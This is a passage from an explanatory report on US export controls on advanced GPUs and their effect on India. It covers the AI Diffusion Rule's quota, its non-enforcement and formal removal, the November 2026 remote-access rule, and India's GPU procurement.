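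The rule would also have given Washington bargaining power. India could have doubled its quota by giving assurances, and its companies would probably have needed a government agreement to obtain VEU status. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world's AI market. Sahu and Rao expected those terms to last, because switching an Indian data centre built to US requirements to Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's, would be costly.

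### Objections to the rule

In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticised the single quota for giving India the same amount as the Solomon Islands, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS. The criticism of the quota seems fair, because a limit of 50,000 GPUs would not have constrained a small island state, whereas many companies would have had to share it in a country as large as India.

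Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, criticized the controls in a series of blog posts between December 2024 and February 2025. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to breach the 7% limit for a single country. The same limit would have constrained any cloud company that wanted to concentrate its growth in India.

CSIS's broader objection was political. It argued that telling a country it may not try to build frontier models is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. This was its answer to the possible defense that Tier 2 countries would lose little because few were close to building such models. CSIS expected these countries to gradually reduce their dependence on the US and turn to openly published models, to which China was the leading contributor. The Diplomat also thought the rule could backfire. CSIS acknowledged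 that these drawbacks might be acceptable if policymakers believed that human-level AI was only two or three years away and that its spread was very dangerous.

Sahu and Rao focused more on practical problems. FedRAMP High is routine for American cloud companies but could strain smaller Indian operators, and many Indian businesses still rely on Chinese suppliers. India also lacked the regulatory capacity to track the TPP of different chips as companies bought them. They still advised working within the rule by seeking national VEU approvals and government assurances, while exploring more open chip designs for the long term.

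### Would the quota have constrained India's plans?

The government's plans would have fitted within the quota. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, which gives researchers and companies subsidised access to GPUs, aimed to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 of them, according to Sahu and Rao. Even 18,000 H100s would have used 36% of the quota. Eleven unrelated companies could have imported that many in one year as small orders, without using the quota.

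The choice of chip could have changed this. If all 18,000 had been B200s, they would have used about 82% of the quota. The same number of GB300s would have exceeded it by more than a third but fit within a doubled quota.

Private demand is the larger uncertainty. CSIS counted India among the countries whose AI plans depended on much more computing power, and expected the rule to hurt countries planning large data centres without the big American cloud companies. Sahu and Rao described the ordinary licences as first come, first served, so one or two large private projects could have used up what the IndiaAI Mission left of India's allocation. Any later project above the small-order limit would then have needed VEU status, and probably also an agreement between India and the United States.

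## How did the US rule end, and what can India buy now?

Most Indian companies can buy advanced GPUs in any quantity without a US licence, as they could before 2025. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but left India's Tier 2 limits in its regulations until 19 November 2026. The rule that removed them also created a new control covering Indian data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese or Russian companies.

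### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In a news release quoted by the research company Kharon, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

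BIS could delete the regulation only by publishing a new rule, not by issuing a news release. Until it published one, India's quota of about 50,000 H100s remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it had withdrawn the draft by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The agenda entry gave no terms for India, and BIS did not publish the draft before withdrawing it.

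The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, then questioned how BIS had suspended the old rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO whether the Congressional Review Act covered the May 2025 announcement. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can reject it.

The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only a first step towards a new regulation. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, GAO agreed that this was true of the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet taken the legal steps to carry it out. But GAO found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, because it was final, applied to every exporter and suspended their obligations.

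BIS did not start enforcing the limits after the decision, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. A company that had sold GPUs to India beyond the Tier 2 limits could in theory face penalties later. The risk was probably small, since BIS would have had to punish companies for relying on its own announcement.

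Throughout this period, the US kept its November 2023 licence requirement for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Group D:5), such as China or Russia. The May 2025 announcement had caused confusion about this requirement, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company's Indian subsidiary therefore needed a licence even while BIS was not enforcing India's quota.

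### India under the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the earlier rule. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while BIS collected comments. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, which was the legal basis for India's quota, and the controls on model weights. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout. According to the BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and BIS published it.

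Exports to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 again need a licence, as they did before 2025. The rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. India is not one of these five countries, and it was not in any of the three D groups when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Transaction | Is a BIS licence needed? |
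|---|---|
| Selling advanced GPUs to an Indian company for use in India | Generally no |
| Selling them to the Indian subsidiary of a company from Group D:5 or Macau | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Selling them to an Indian data centre known to supply such companies with more than 12 million TPP | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Sending them to an Indian company's data centre in Singapore or another of the five countries | Yes, since November 2026 |

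The last row could matter to Indian cloud companies that want to expand in Southeast Asia. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transaction, but Indian companies are not. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than an Indian competitor could.

India's position could also change quickly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. India could lose the favourable status it has held since 2018, when BIS placed it in Group A:5.

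Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. These are the licence exception for companies that make or develop hardware and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### Indian data centres with Chinese or Russian customers

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced GPUs could legally rent them in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

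The new rule narrows that gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. That is about 760 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each), 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 200 GB300s. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, sharing work and copying data. An Indian operator could not avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, because the total would be 800.

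The control also covers chips that are already in India. If an operator imports GPUs for Indian customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were doing this before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

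For most Indian operators, the main effect will probably be more paperwork. Sellers must check their customers carefully, including for indirect Chinese ownership, so an Indian data centre may have to disclose who rents its machines even if it has no Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reported on 26 November that sellers were already warning neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, about Chinese customers.

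### Chip designers and packaging plants

The rule also changes how companies outside the US can have advanced processors made. When a fab or packaging company handles a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip. BIS (2026), in a notice published in April, listed three ways to overcome that presumption. They depend on the status of the chip's designer or on an approved packaging company. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean report, explains them:

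- BIS has approved or authorised the designer.
- The fab verifies the chip itself.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms that the chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

Only the first remains open to designers that are located in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five newly listed countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

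Designers with both their offices and their ultimate parent in India keep all three options, but a Bengaluru design company with a Singaporean parent does not. India's two best-known plants fall outside the presumption, because Micron's Sanand plant packages memory and the Dholera fab will make nothing below 28 nm. The presumption would matter more to an Indian packaging company that wanted to work on advanced processors, because the company would need BIS approval before it could use the third option for its customers.

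### How many GPUs has India obtained?

The IndiaAI Mission's pool of GPUs grew well beyond the original plan. In January 2025 the government said that cloud companies had offered it 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. The total reached 34,333 at the end of May and about 38,000 by late 2025. In February 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for another 20,000.

These totals count the processors that private companies have agreed to make available, so they may overstate how many were running on each date. The 12,896 H100s would have used about 26% of India's Tier 2 quota. If all 38,000 processors had been H100s, they would have used 76%, though the pool also contained weaker and stronger models.

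Private plans would have exceeded the quota sooner. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, announced in February 2026 that it would spend more than $2 billion on a cluster of 20,736 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the generation used in the GB300. It planned to start the cluster by August. At 60,000 TPP each, the chips total about 1.24 billion TPP, more than one and a half times India's entire quota. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Yotta would have needed advance approval as a validated end user, or India would have had to give the assurances that could double its quota.

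American companies have announced larger sums. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh. In December, Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India over four years. Both figures are for future spending and include much besides chips, and Google also uses processors of its own design, so the figures can't be converted into a number of GPUs.

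### What the US and India have agreed about GPUs

In February 2025, a month after the US issued the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and Prime Minister Modi agreed to draw up a plan for AI infrastructure by the end of the year. The plan was to identify obstacles to financing, building and powering large data centres in India that use American technology.

In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre equipment. India also joined Pax Silica that month, a US-led group on AI supply chains.

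The trade statement shows that Washington wants to sell GPUs to India, which makes new restrictions less likely. But it does not guarantee a particular number of chips or exempt India from licence requirements that BIS might introduce later.

### Did licensing hold India back?

The rule probably didn't reduce India's stock of GPUs by much. BIS never enforced the quota, so Indian companies that wanted more GPUs after May 2025 did not have to wait for its permission. The rule may have delayed some orders between January and May 2025, when buyers expected it to apply, but it can't explain the size of India's stock a year later.

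Price is a more convincing explanation. The government set aside about ₹4,564 crore (₹45.6 billion, or roughly $530 million) over five years for the computing part of the IndiaAI Mission. The CSIS estimate for the whole quota implies a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the budget would buy about 21,000 GPUs, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. The government instead pays up to 40% of the cost of renting GPUs from private companies, so the same budget can support the use of more GPUs.

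The subsidy is also a sign that many Indian researchers and start-ups could use more computing power but can't pay the market price for it. Yotta's order suggests that at least one company expects enough paying customers for a large cluster, though that expectation could prove wrong.

Power was less of an obstacle at the scale of the old quota. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling. Running 50,000 of them would take around 70 megawatts, and India had more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in 2025. Supplying electricity is much harder for a one-gigawatt campus, which could power about 700,000 H100s.

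### Access to American models

India is also concerned about depending on US AI models, and in June 2026 it sought assurance that its access to them would not be cut off abruptly. A right to buy GPUs only partly protects against this. If new sales stop, a data centre in India can keep running the chips it already has, but a model that runs on an American company's servers stops being available as soon as the company closes access. Indian users could switch to models with openly published weights and run them on local GPUs, though the best of these are some months behind the leading American models.
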